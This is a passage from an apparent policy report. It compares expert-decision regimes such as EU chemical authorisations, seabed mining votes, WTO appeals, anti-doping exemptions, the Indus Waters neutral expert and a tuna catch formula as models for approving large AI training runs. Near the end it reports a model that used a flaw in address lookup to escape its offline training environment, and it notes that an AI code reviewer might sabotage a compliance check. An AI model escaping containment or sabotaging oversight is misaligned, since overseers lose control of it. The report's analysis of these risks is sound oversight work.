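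Legal scholars disagree about how demanding the ruling was. Joseph Corkin, whom Paskalev cites, thought EU institutions would nearly always be able to find enough evidence to protect a decision from challenge. Damian Chalmers and Elizabeth Fisher thought the burden was too heavy, and Paskalev shares their concern that institutions "effectively never" departed from their advisers again. If that is right, formally non-binding advice became close to binding, because following it was much safer in court. But Paskalev gives no count of decisions before and after 2002, and institutions may also have followed advice because they agreed with it.

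Giving reasons can also restrict an institution's later choices. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) supported growing a genetically modified potato because it judged that resistance to certain antibiotics was very unlikely to pass from the potato to people, and that those antibiotics were unimportant in medicine. The World Health Organization then classed the antibiotics as very important. EFSA answered that either reason was enough by itself, but according to Paskalev, the episode considerably damaged its credibility. Critics would have had much less to challenge if EFSA had never published its reasoning.

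### Permission to keep using lead chromates

Pfizer's case was about a new ban. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, is closer to the methyl bromide system because it bans certain very dangerous substances and then lets companies apply to keep using them. Two committees at the European Chemicals Agency advise on each application, one on the risk and the other on the economic and social effects. The Commission then puts a draft decision to a vote of national representatives and adopts the final decision itself.

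Under REACH, a company can get an authorisation by showing that it controls the risk adequately. If it can't, it can get one only if the benefits of the use outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative. The Commission has to take the committees' opinions "into account" but doesn't have to agree with them.

In November 2013, DCC Maastricht applied to sell two pigments, a yellow and a red, that contain lead chromates. Manufacturers valued the pigments for bright, durable paint on bridges, cranes, warning signs and roads, but the pigments also cause cancer and harm reproduction. The company asked for six uses of each pigment, and the committees gave an opinion on every one. The committee on economic and social effects broadly supported the application and accepted that suitable alternatives were lacking. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out these facts in *Commission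 v Sweden* (2021), the judgment that ended the case.

Others disagreed. During the public consultation, one participant submitted evidence suggesting that alternatives were available on the EU market, under certain conditions, for all the uses. Two member states and Norway told the committee of national representatives that nobody used lead chromates for yellow road markings on their territory, and one of those states had banned that use 20 years earlier. *The Swedish government sued the EU Commission and won*, by the campaign group ChemSec, adds that Swedish manufacturers had done without the pigments for 30 years. Still, 23 member states voted for the draft, three against, and two abstained.

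The Commission granted the authorisation in September 2016. It concluded that the company did not control the risk adequately, so it used the route that is open only when there are no alternatives. It capped sales at 2,100 tonnes a year of the yellow pigment and 900 of the red, and set an early review date of May 2019 for two of the uses. It also allowed the pigments only where nothing else would perform well enough, and told the company's customers to send evidence by June 2017 that they needed the pigments.

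Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court (the renamed Court of First Instance) annulled the decision in March 2019. According to *The European Court annulled an authorisation*, a commentary by the environmental law group ClientEarth, the court had never before examined whether an authorisation was legal. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2021. The judges found no real restriction in the condition that customers use the pigments only where no alternative would work, because it merely repeated the legal test that the Commission should already have applied. The request for evidence by June 2017 was worse for the Commission's case, because it showed that the Commission was still unsure about alternatives when it granted the authorisation.

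The Commission replied that no technical assessment is certain. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly agreed, saying that the Commission may authorise a use if it has examined enough reliable evidence and the remaining doubt is negligible. The Commission also argued that it had been certain, because it had required any alternative to perform just as well as the pigments, and none did. The judges answered that such a standard would be unlawful. A substitute nearly always performs a little worse in some respect, so a rule against any loss of performance would defeat the law's aim of replacing dangerous substances. The same difficulty had arisen over methyl bromide, where nobody had settled how much extra cost a grower should bear.

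The authorisation failed even though the expert committee and 23 governments supported it. An institution must therefore give reasons when it follows its advisers as well as when it departs from them. The usefulness of a favourable opinion depends on the evidence in it, and the Commission had its own duty to check that the legal conditions were met.

The Council could ban an antibiotic on inconclusive evidence because EU law allows precaution when human health is at risk, but the Commission could not permit a pigment on inconclusive evidence because REACH puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A duty to give reasons enforces whatever standard the law already sets, so a treaty that required reasons without specifying who bears the burden of proof would achieve little.

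REACH lets a company that applied in time keep selling until the Commission decides, so annulling the authorisation would have let DCC Maastricht sell without caps or an early review while it waited for a new decision. The General Court had assumed that annulment would stop the sales, partly because the Commission had wrongly told it so. To protect public health, the Court of Justice kept the unlawful authorisation in force until the Commission took a new decision.

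The case changed later practice. The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), a note by its officials, acknowledged that applications now raised the question of whether suitable alternatives were available in general, which the Commission had not previously considered. IPEN's *EU Court Closes Door on Unjustified Use of Dangerous Chemicals* quotes a ChemSec adviser as saying that the Commission and national governments had until then been "extremely permissive". But the problem persisted, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled another authorisation, for chromium trioxide, this time at the European Parliament's request, as Agence Europe reported.

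Sweden and the Parliament could sue because EU law lets member states and the main institutions challenge almost any binding EU decision. A painter exposed to lead dust would have found it much harder, because private parties generally have to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. Companies that lose a permission usually meet that test easily, as Pfizer did. The duty to give reasons therefore protects the public less well than it protects applicants, unless a government or institution is willing to sue. Most of the treaties on exemptions do not let any court hear such challenges. A duty to give reasons would still help critics under those treaties, but a government that gave poor reasons would risk only embarrassment.

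### The reversed vote on the seabed

A rule that lets a finding stand unless a set majority rejects it doesn't depend on a court. Governments on the International Seabed Authority's Council may reject a recommended mining plan for any reason, but only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. Under the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*, three of the chambers have four members each, one for large consumers of the minerals, one for large investors in seabed mining, and one for countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. Developing countries make up the fourth.

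The table applies the rule to three votes in the 36-member Council. In each vote, one four-member chamber is divided as shown, and the other three chambers side with the overall majority.

| Votes on the plan in the full Council | Votes in the divided chamber | Result if the experts recommended the plan | Result if they advised against it or made no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for, 32 against, 3 abstaining | 1 for, 3 abstaining | Approved | Not approved |
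| 6 for, 30 against | 2 for, 2 against | Approved | Not approved |
| 30 for, 6 against | 2 for, 2 against | Approved | Approved |

In the top row, a single government saves the plan because it is the only one in its chamber to vote and abstentions do not count. The other two rows show that the rule makes it easier to permit a plan than to refuse one. When one chamber is tied, thirty governments can approve a plan against the experts' advice but cannot refuse a plan the experts support.

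Other provisions besides the 60-day deadline also favor approval. The agreement sends disputes over a refusal to the law-of-the-sea convention's dispute procedures, but the same paragraph provides no procedure for a government that objects to an approval. The investors' chamber consists of four of the eight countries that have invested most in seabed mining, and the agreement's voting rules don't stop a country from voting on a plan it sponsors.

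A plan can still be approved without the experts' support, but it needs 24 votes if all 36 governments on the Council vote, and three opponents in one small chamber can block it. The agreement therefore gives most power to whoever controls the recommendation. The expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, decides by a simple majority of the members voting. Suppose 40 of its members vote, and then all 36 governments vote. If the experts split 21 to 19 in favour, two governments in the same small chamber can save the plan. If they split 20 to 20, there is no recommendation, and the plan needs 24 governments. Because one expert's vote can change how much support a plan needs, governments have a strong reason to care who sits on the commission. They nominate its members, and the Council elects them.

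The Council is not known to have rejected any plan that the commission had recommended. It has approved about thirty plans for exploration, but this record is a weak test of the rule, because exploration disturbs far less of the seabed than mining would and some of the early plans hardly needed a decision. Under the 1994 agreement, plans from "registered pioneer investors", which had begun work before the convention took effect, counted as approved once the body preparing the new Authority had certified that the investors met their obligations.

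Commercial mining will be a harder test, and the agreement again favours the applicant. A country whose company intends to apply can require the Council to finish the rules for mining within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" a pending plan under whatever principles already exist. Nauru made this request in 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules unfinished, and governments disagreed about whether that wording required them to approve a plan.

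### How the WTO's appeal body ran out of judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) went further than the seabed treaty. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required every government's agreement. Under the WTO, members adopted each ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agreed to reject it. They never did, and the rulings were final in practice. The rulings interpreted trade law, so the system offers little evidence about scientific findings, but it is the best-known test of this kind of voting rule against a large country's determined opposition.

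Losing governments could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members serving four-year terms, with three hearing each case. The United States came to believe that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers. American officials complained that it created obligations governments had never accepted, treated its past rulings as precedent and missed its deadlines. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism. Under WTO rules, three-quarters of the members could have corrected the Appellate Body by adopting an official interpretation of the treaties, but they had never used that power.

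The United States could still block appointments to the Appellate Body, because filling a seat required every member's agreement. In 2016 it blocked a second term for one judge, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. When two more terms ended in December 2019, only one judge remained, and the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals.

Members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that lost could now appeal to a body with no judges and leave the case unresolved. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled for the EU in a dispute over nickel ore exports. The losing side effectively regained the veto it had lost in 1995. The EU, China, Canada and several others agreed in 2020 to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead, but the United States did not join.

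A single government could block a judge's appointment but had no chance of overturning a ruling. Members could have avoided this mismatch by letting judges stay until their successors arrived, or by allowing a large majority to fill empty seats. Neither change would have answered the American complaint that governments had no realistic way to correct rulings they thought wrong. A powerful country that must either accept every ruling or disable the institution may eventually disable it. Setting a threshold for rejecting rulings that a large coalition could reach might have relieved some of that pressure, though the United States would still have needed allies.

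### Spain, Portugal and the fines of 2016

EU governments have agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. In 2003 the Commission wanted stricter steps against France and Germany, but too few ministers voted for these steps, and the Council put both cases on hold. After the euro crisis, the EU reversed the vote for fines on euro countries. Under Regulation 1173/2011, a fine the Commission recommends takes effect unless the Council rejects it within ten days by a *qualified majority*, which requires both a set share of the countries voting and a set share of their population. Governments that supported the offending country could no longer stop a fine by withholding their votes.

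Spain's deficit for 2015 was about 5% of GDP and Portugal's about 4.4%. In May 2016, a few weeks before a Spanish election, the Commission postponed its decision on both countries. In July it found that neither had taken effective action, and on 12 July the ministers agreed. Their agreement required the Commission to recommend fines within 20 days, normally 0.2% of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. But the regulation allowed the Commission to reduce or cancel a fine in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country. Both countries sent requests, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero. The Council accepted this in August.

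The leniency therefore came from the Commission's recommendation, before the reversed vote could affect a fine. The vote then protected that leniency, because a minister who wanted a real fine would have needed a qualified majority to change the recommendation, the same majority an opponent would have needed to reject a recommended fine. A reversed vote makes whatever the recommending body proposes harder to overturn, including a proposal to do nothing.

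The decision was defensible. About a fifth of the Spanish workforce was unemployed, both countries had been through severe recessions, and a fine would have added to the deficits it was meant to punish. The rules also gave the Commission this discretion. But the Commission is a political institution with members nominated by governments, and it knew that many governments did not want fines. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said publicly that spring that the Commission gave France leeway on its budget because it was France.

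It is impossible to know whether ministers would have let a real fine stand, because the Commission never gave them one to vote on. An independent expert panel might have been harder to persuade, particularly if its mandate covered only facts and someone else decided on leniency. Governments could still have influenced the panel by changing its membership or working methods, as the Montreal Protocol parties did when they reformed MBTOC in 2004. A treaty that uses a reversed vote for exemptions could at least require the panel to publish its findings before governments comment on them, and to explain any later change.

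## Findings that are final: medical exemptions in sport, river disputes and catch formulas

Under a reversed vote, governments can still reject a finding if enough of them agree. In a few fields they have given up even that power. Physicians decide whether an athlete may take a banned medicine, and an engineer decides whether certain Indian dams meet the design limits in a treaty with Pakistan. For southern bluefin tuna, governments kept the legal power to set the catch limit, but in practice they use a formula to set it.

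### Medical exemptions for athletes

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and sports organisations run jointly, publishes a list of banned substances and methods. Insulin is on the list, so a diabetic swimmer needs a *therapeutic use exemption* to take it without committing a doping offence. A panel of physicians evaluates her application, as the soft tennis federation ISTF (2024) explains in its policy for players.

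SEARADO's *Criteria for Granting TUE*, a guide from the anti-doping organisation for South-East Asia, sets four criteria for an athlete seeking a medical exemption to use a banned treatment. She must have a clearly diagnosed condition that requires the treatment. The treatment must not significantly enhance her performance beyond what she could do in normal health. There must be no reasonable permitted alternative. Finally, the need must not result from earlier doping, so a runner whose body stopped making testosterone because he took steroids cannot get an exemption for testosterone on that ground.

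The criterion on alternatives resembles the one for methyl bromide, but it is easier to apply because the physicians consider one patient, not the cost of a refusal to an industry. They still need judgement in some cases. A pistol shooter with heart disease may need beta blockers, which slow the heart and also steady the hands. If the drug would make her aim better than it would be in normal health, the panel has to refuse, even if her illness is real.

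New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission promises athletes an answer within 21 days of a complete application. Under the anti-doping code, if a panel takes unreasonably long to decide, the application counts as refused, and the athlete can challenge the refusal. Seabed applications, by contrast, count as approved if the Council does not respond.

A sport's international federation must recognise a national panel's exemption before it counts at international events. If the federation refuses, the athlete can take the case to WADA, which has its own committee of physicians. WADA's *International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions* covers this recognition process and WADA's power to review decisions. WADA can also reverse an exemption that nobody has challenged. International athletes can make a final appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a tribunal in Lausanne, while national-level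 athletes appeal to a body in their own country. No minister or federation board votes on the case at any stage, and anyone who objects must argue that the physicians applied the criteria wrongly.

WADA's database recorded 636 exemptions in 2013, 897 in 2014 and 1,330 in 2015. Part of the increase probably came from better reporting, because from 2015 a new version of the code required anti-doping bodies to enter their decisions. The figures leave out refused applications, so they don't show how strict the panels were.

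### Do athletes abuse the exemptions?

The main criticism is that athletes use exemptions to dope legally. It became prominent in September 2016, when hackers, whom American prosecutors later linked to Russian military intelligence, published athletes' confidential records. The records showed that the British cyclist Bradley Wiggins had received exemptions for injections of triamcinolone, a corticosteroid, shortly before three major races, including the 2012 Tour de France, which he won. Wiggins said he needed the drug for a pollen allergy that aggravated his asthma. In 2018 a committee of the British Parliament concluded that his team had used triamcinolone to improve his power relative to his weight. Wiggins and the team denied this, and no anti-doping body charged him.

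If the committee was right, the safeguard failed even though nobody had overruled the physicians. Those physicians rely largely on diagnoses and test results from the athlete's own doctors, who may exaggerate the need. Medical confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to notice a pattern of suspicious timing. In this case the public found out only because somebody stole the files.

The best statistical evidence suggests that abuse of medical exemptions is not widespread at the Olympics. Alan Vernec and David Healy studied individual events at the five Games from 2010 to 2018. Athletes with exemptions accounted for 181 of 20,139 entries, or 0.9%, and won 21 of 2,062 medals. They were 1.13 times as likely to win a medal as other athletes, with a margin of error from 0.73 to 1.65, so the study found no clear advantage. However, that range does not rule out a substantial benefit, and an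 average over all exemptions would not reveal a few well-timed ones. Vernec, the lead author, was also medical director of WADA, which oversees the exemption system.

WADA has since revised the rules in its *International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions* (2025), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, WADA's summary of the changes in the second draft, a new article specifies who is responsible for assessing the criteria. This may make decisions more consistent, but it would not help much against a misleading medical file.

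### An engineer between India and Pakistan

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan most of the water of the three western ones. India must let the western rivers flow to Pakistan, but it may build hydroelectric plants on them if their design stays within listed limits. This permission works like an exemption from the general rule.

The World Bank (2018), which helped negotiate the treaty and signed it, describes three levels of handling disagreements. A commission with one member from each country handles "questions". A *neutral expert*, who must be a highly qualified engineer, resolves "differences" on technical points listed in the treaty. A court of arbitration made up of lawyers and engineers hears "disputes". The neutral expert's decision is binding, and neither government votes on it.

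India and Pakistan did not use a neutral expert for 45 years, until they failed to agree on Baglihar, a 450-megawatt plant that India was building on the Chenab. Pakistan asked for an expert in January 2005, and in May the World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer. He held five meetings with the two governments, visited the site and a hydraulic model of the dam, and delivered his decision on 12 February 2007.

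The table draws on the Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007) and on an article by the consultant I. M. Sahai in Water Power Magazine. *Pondage* is the stored water that lets a plant vary its output with demand, and *freeboard* is the height of the dam above the full water level.

| Disputed point | India's design | Pakistan's position | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
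| Spillway for floodwater | With gates | No gates, or surface gates placed as high as possible | Gates allowed |
| Low outlets for floodwater and silt | Five | Opposed | Allowed |
| Flood the dam must withstand | 16,500 m³ per second | 14,900 m³ per second | 16,500 m³ per second |
| Freeboard | 4.5 m | 3 m (0.84 m in another account) | 3 m |
| Pondage | 37.5 million m³ | 6.22 million m³ | 32.56 million m³ |
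| Elevation of the turbine intakes | 818 m | 825 m | 821 m |

Pakistan cared most about the gates and outlets, because large openings low in the dam would let India empty the reservoir and then hold back large amounts of water to refill it. Lafitte examined a database of about 13,000 dams and found that conditions at Baglihar required gates. According to Business Recorder's *Baglihar Dam and Hydroelectric Project*, 89% of comparable spillways had gates. He also decided that the treaty allowed India to use advances in dam design since 1960, including better methods of removing silt.

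### Two governments claim victory

Both governments claimed victory the same day. Pakistan's water minister said his country had succeeded on three of the four main issues and told India it had a "moral, legal and political obligation" to comply. India's minister pointed out that the overall design had survived. India accepted the decision and prepared to make the changes. Pakistan's minister did not reject it, but said his country could still raise the spillway issue "at an appropriate forum".

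India won fewer points than Pakistan, but they were the larger ones. It kept 87% of its planned pondage and all of the gates and outlets. How far Pakistan won on freeboard depends on the source. Water Power Magazine reports that Pakistan had asked for 3 metres, in which case it got the full reduction it wanted. But according to a US Embassy New Delhi cable, *Both Sides Victorious in Baglihar Verdict, India Perhaps More So* (2007), Pakistan had asked for 0.84 metres, in which case it got less than half.

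The two sides also disagreed about Lafitte's reasoning. On pondage, the Indian embassy wrote that he had confirmed India's method of calculation and merely assumed a slightly different daily pattern of power generation. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, wrote that he had found India's method contrary to the treaty. The two governments did not have to settle this because he had given them a number, and rival governments can accept a precise result more easily than a shared explanation of it.

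Having an outsider decide also helped politically. An Indian newspaper editor told the American diplomats that it made the verdict acceptable in Pakistan, where anything India proposed would have been resisted. A former Indian envoy complained that Pakistan could have had the same dam 15 years earlier, since India had already offered to lower it. If so, the binding decision let Pakistan accept a compromise it had found hard to accept from India.

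Still, compliance required very little of India. Its embassy expected no difficulty in raising the intakes, and the plant would run at peak power for about as many hours a week as before. Nobody knows whether India would have obeyed an order to remove the gates from the nearly finished dam.

### A final decision, but not a precedent

Lafitte's approach did not "deeply influence all future interpretations" of the treaty, although the Indian embassy had expected it to. In 2013 a court of arbitration restricted India's use of low outlets to flush silt out of later reservoirs, a technique Lafitte had favoured. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025) reports that another court, in a case Pakistan began in 2016, went further and held that India must follow the treaty's design limits strictly, even where engineers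 would now consider another design best.

The court also held that a neutral expert's decision is final only for the particular matter and plant. India could therefore keep the gates at Baglihar, but it could not rely on the decision for its next dam. This limit is useful because an engineer who misreads a treaty in one case does not change it for later cases, and the parties can respect his decision without accepting his view of the law.

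### Two cases about the same dams

The next dispute concerned Kishenganga, a 330-megawatt plant that India completed in 2018, and Ratle, an 850-megawatt plant still under construction on the Chenab. In August 2016 Pakistan requested a court of arbitration. In October India asked for a neutral expert to answer largely the same questions. The World Bank had no power under the treaty to choose between the requests, so it paused both in December. Talks failed, and in 2022 the Bank appointed Michel Lino as neutral expert and also appointed the court's chairman. India took part in Lino's proceedings but refused to recognise the court. Although both governments had agreed that technical findings would be final, they disagreed for six years about who should make them.

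In January 2025 Lino ruled that he had the authority to decide the points India had put to him. Three months later, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and said it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" ended its support for cross-border terrorism. In May the two countries fought for four days.

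India then asked Lino to suspend the case it had begun. He refused, saying that a suspension would give one side "the ability unilaterally to decide when the proceedings are to stop and resume", according to *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026), a press release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administers the case. India withdrew, and in November 2025 Lino heard Pakistan alone in Vienna. The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* described his process as discontinued, but he has continued without India and in May 2026 issued instructions for modelling specialists to assist him.

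However, Lino could not stop construction. In early 2025 Pakistan asked him to get India to promise not to pour concrete for part of Ratle's spillway until 30 days after his next site visit. He found that the treaty gave him no power to demand this. He also warned that India might finish the spillway and intakes before his decision and then have to alter them. Pakistan later asked for an early ruling on some parts of the design. Lino refused that too, because the parts depended on one another and deciding them separately might lead him to overlook something. His reason was sound engineering, but an unfavourable finding is much more expensive to obey once the dam is finished.

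On 31 August 2026 the court of arbitration, using broader powers, ruled unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force. It also ordered India not to raise the concrete of Ratle's dam wall and intakes above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's final decision. Latif (2026), in *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*, reports that Lino's decision is now due in July 2027, almost eleven years after India asked for an expert. The Baglihar case took just over two years from request to decision.

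According to Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan*, the court found no clause that allows one country to suspend the treaty. It held that India's accusations, even if true, would not amount to a serious breach of an agreement about water. India replied that the court's rulings would have "no effect" on its projects. In October 2026, Business Standard's *The river in between* described India's terms as unchanged.

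### What the suspension can teach about binding findings

The immediate cause of India's suspension of the treaty was an armed attack, not an adverse expert ruling. Lino's only major decision so far had gone India's way. India had asked Pakistan to renegotiate in 2023 and 2024 and had objected to the court for years, but those complaints mainly concerned the treaty's terms and the existence of two parallel cases. They are therefore poor evidence that states abandon agreements because technical findings bind them.

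The record before 2025 is more encouraging. Khaleej Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) notes that both countries had honoured the treaty since 1960 despite three wars. Pakistan, the weaker party on the river, gained a way to challenge dams without relying on India's goodwill. But the two countries have carried out only one neutral expert decision on a dam's design, Baglihar, and one case cannot show that such findings work reliably between rivals.

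Events since 2025 show that calling a finding final prevents a government from voting it down but not from leaving the process. Lino can complete his decision without India, and the decision could matter if relations improve, because it would identify what India has to rebuild. Until then, Pakistan has no practical means of enforcing its legal right.

### A formula for southern bluefin tuna

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) has avoided some of the usual annual bargaining over fish. Since 2011 its members have used a *management procedure*, a fixed rule for turning data into a total catch limit. Scientists tested candidate rules on simulated tuna populations, and governments then picked one. Members adopted the present rule, the Cape Town Procedure, in 2019 because the earlier one needed data from an aerial survey of young fish that had ended.

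The rule uses three kinds of data. In *gene-tagging*, scientists take tissue samples from young fish, release the fish and later look for the same DNA in the catch. Suppose they release 5,000 fish, later test 10,000 caught fish and find 20 matches. One in 500 of the tested fish was therefore among those released, which implies a population of about 2.5 million. *Close-kin mark-recapture* similarly estimates the number of adults by using DNA to find parent-offspring and half-sibling pairs. The more adults there are, the less often two sampled fish are related. The third kind of data is the catch rate of Japanese longline boats, or fish caught per unit of fishing effort.

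The three sources partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. Catch rates come from a fleet whose country benefits from a larger quota, and they can also rise because crews get better at finding fish. In 2006, a review of Japanese markets found signs of large unreported catches over many years. The genetic methods are much harder for a fleet to distort.

The formula produces a recommended catch limit that lasts three years and can change by at most 3,000 tonnes at a time. It is designed to give at least a 50% chance that the stock's capacity to reproduce will exceed 30% of its original level by 2035. CCSBT specifies that nobody may change the formula after governments have selected it, so a member that dislikes the upcoming result cannot propose a different calculation.

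The catch formula's result is legally advice, as with methyl bromide. The scientists send it to the commission "for decision", and under the members' resolution, quoted in a meeting paper by CCSBT (2025), the procedure "shall be used to guide" the limit. But here governments approved the method before they knew what figure it would produce, so rejecting the figure means rejecting their own rule.

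### When the scientists can set the formula aside

A formula can set a bad limit in conditions its designers did not test. The commission therefore has a process for *exceptional circumstances*. The scientific committee asks whether such circumstances exist, then how severe they are, and only then whether to change the advice. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* reserves this process for cases where the formula's limit would be "highly risky or highly inappropriate" and rules out "tinkering" with the number.

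The committee has recently found exceptional circumstances twice and kept the formula's result both times. In 2025 the reason was a change in the gene-tagging programme and doubt about its future. The committee still ran the formula and recommended an increase from 20,647 to 23,647 tonnes for 2027 to 2029. In 2026 the reason was an unusually high Japanese catch rate for 2025. The committee judged the risk to the stock to be low and did not change its advice, and CCSBT reports that governments adopted 23,647 tonnes.

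Governments have followed the formula closely and, unlike EU fisheries ministers, have not routinely set limits above the scientific advice. In the first round, in 2011, they phased in the recommended increase, which was more cautious than the formula required. They also adopted the formula's result for 2024 to 2026, which raised the limit from 17,647 to 20,647 tonnes. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025) reports that members now argue about how to divide the catch among countries, not about the total.

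The stock has been recovering in the meantime. The scientists estimated its reproductive capacity at 23% of the original level in 2023 and 28% in 2026, and they expect it to reach the target by 2028, seven years early. The formula probably contributed to the recovery, but the recovery also made the formula easy to follow, because so far it has produced only higher or unchanged limits. If it cut the catch by 3,000 tonnes, governments would have to explain the cut to their fishing industries, which would test the members' commitment much better.

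### What the working cases have in common

In each arrangement, the experts answer a narrow question. The physicians consider one patient, the neutral expert considers the listed features of one plant, and the tuna formula produces a total catch but no national shares. Others decide the larger disputes, such as whether India may build on the western rivers at all. The boundaries of the experts' questions also need to be clear. The Kishenganga and Ratle dispute was delayed for six years because the treaty let each side take nearly the same complaint to a different body.

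The parties also wrote the criteria before the case arose, which makes a loss easier to accept because nobody designed the rule against the loser. Writing criteria in advance works best when they can be measured. The tuna formula leaves almost no room for interpretation, whereas the Indus treaty's reference to "sound and economical design" let an engineer and a court reach different views of what it allowed. Whether the risks of training an AI system can be stated as precisely as a dam's freeboard depends on the available tests.

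Every arrangement has some way to correct mistakes, but only athletes have an ordinary appeal on the merits. In river disputes between India and Pakistan, an expert's decision on matters within his competence binds even a later court of arbitration. The tuna scientists review their own formula under the rule on exceptional circumstances. A full appeal may matter most for athletes because a panel decides on an individual's health and career, often within three weeks. A slow appeal over a dam could give the builder more time to continue construction.

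These conditions do not ensure compliance. An athlete who ignores the refusal of an exemption faces a ban, and sports bodies control entry to the events. Tuna-fishing countries all lose if the stock collapses. India, however, controls the dam sites and can keep building while Pakistan waits for a decision. Governments may also accept final findings mainly where they expect to lose little. If so, the good record of these arrangements partly reflects which questions governments chose to submit.

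## What experts can establish about a proposed AI training run

An expert panel on AI exemptions could answer only some of the questions put to it, unlike the physicians, the dam engineer and the tuna scientists, who could answer all of theirs. Suppose a company wants to train a model to help discover medicines, and the run would exceed the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The panel could count the company's chips and read its code, but it could only predict what the finished model would be able to do. No test could settle whether the remaining risk was worth taking, because that is a value judgement.

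The table lists the main questions beside the nearest ones that MBTOC faced.

| Question about the training run | How experts could approach it before training | Nearest question about methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|
| How large will the run be? | Calculate it from the hardware and running time | How many tonnes will the growers use? |
| Do the code and data match the application? | Inspect them | Do existing stocks already meet the need? |
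| Can anyone steal the model, or can it reach the internet? | Inspect the facility and try to break in | Does the user keep emissions down? |
| What will the model be able to do? | Predict it from smaller runs and earlier models | Will a substitute work on this crop and soil? |
| Will the model stay within its instructions? | Predict it, with little to go on | None |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Judge it | How much extra cost should a grower bear? |

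### Measuring the size of a run

To estimate the size of a run, the panel multiplies the number of chips by each chip's maximum speed, the running time and the *utilisation*, which is the share of that maximum speed the chips actually achieve. Suppose the company plans to run 900 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation the run would use

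900 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 × 0.4 ≈ 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is just under the cap.

But nobody knows the exact utilisation in advance. If it is between 30% and 50%, and the run lasts 28 to 32 days, the total could be anywhere from 6.5 × 10^23 to 1.24 × 10^24, so the company might break the cap without having lied about its plans. The number format matters even more. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a company that switched to them and kept the same utilisation would reach about 1.9 × 10^24.

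The panel can narrow this range with a second calculation. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.2 trillion tokens would need about 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the first estimate. If the two figures were far apart, inspectors would have reason to look for undeclared work. Once the run starts, they can replace the assumed utilisation with the actual figure from the company's logs.

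Inspectors who do not trust the logs can instead calculate the most operations the chips could have performed. Even at full speed, 900 H100s working on 16-bit numbers need almost 13 days to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP, so a shorter run cannot exceed it. Inspectors need to know only the number of chips, the length of the run and, with certainty, the number format. The method is hard on honest applicants, though, because a company with 40% utilisation would be treated as having performed two and a half times as many operations as it did.

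A company may start from a model that somebody else trained, or use another model to write its training data. The treaty has to specify whether the earlier training and the data generation count as part of the run, because experts can't determine that by measurement.

Experts who know the exact size of a training run still know little about how dangerous it is. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what scale of training produces especially dangerous abilities. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, both above their proposed cap. Each year, better algorithms and data let developers get more ability from the same number of operations. By contrast, a tonne of methyl bromide released into the air does about as much damage now as it did in 2005.

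### Inspecting code, data and security

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, and several would also work for an exempted training run. Auditors could work full-time inside the company, as inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The company could register its research plans in advance. Inspectors could review the training data, and an AI tool could read all of the company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets.

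Some of these methods are not ready for use. With automated code review, inspectors would need to know that the company runs the reviewed code, and that the AI reviewer is competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the check.

All of this applies only to work the company declares. Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of the techniques with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. A panel could therefore confirm that a run matches its description, but would struggle to confirm that the company had not improved its methods elsewhere.

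Experts can also inspect a training run's security more easily than they can guarantee it. In September 2026, an OpenAI model that was supposed to train without internet access found a flaw in the system that looks up web addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. An inspector who reviewed the design a week earlier might well have approved it.

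### Predicting what a model will be able to do

Developers can predict some aspects of a model's performance very accurately. According to its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI used smaller training runs, with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, to forecast the model's final error at predicting text. It also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But on another test, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

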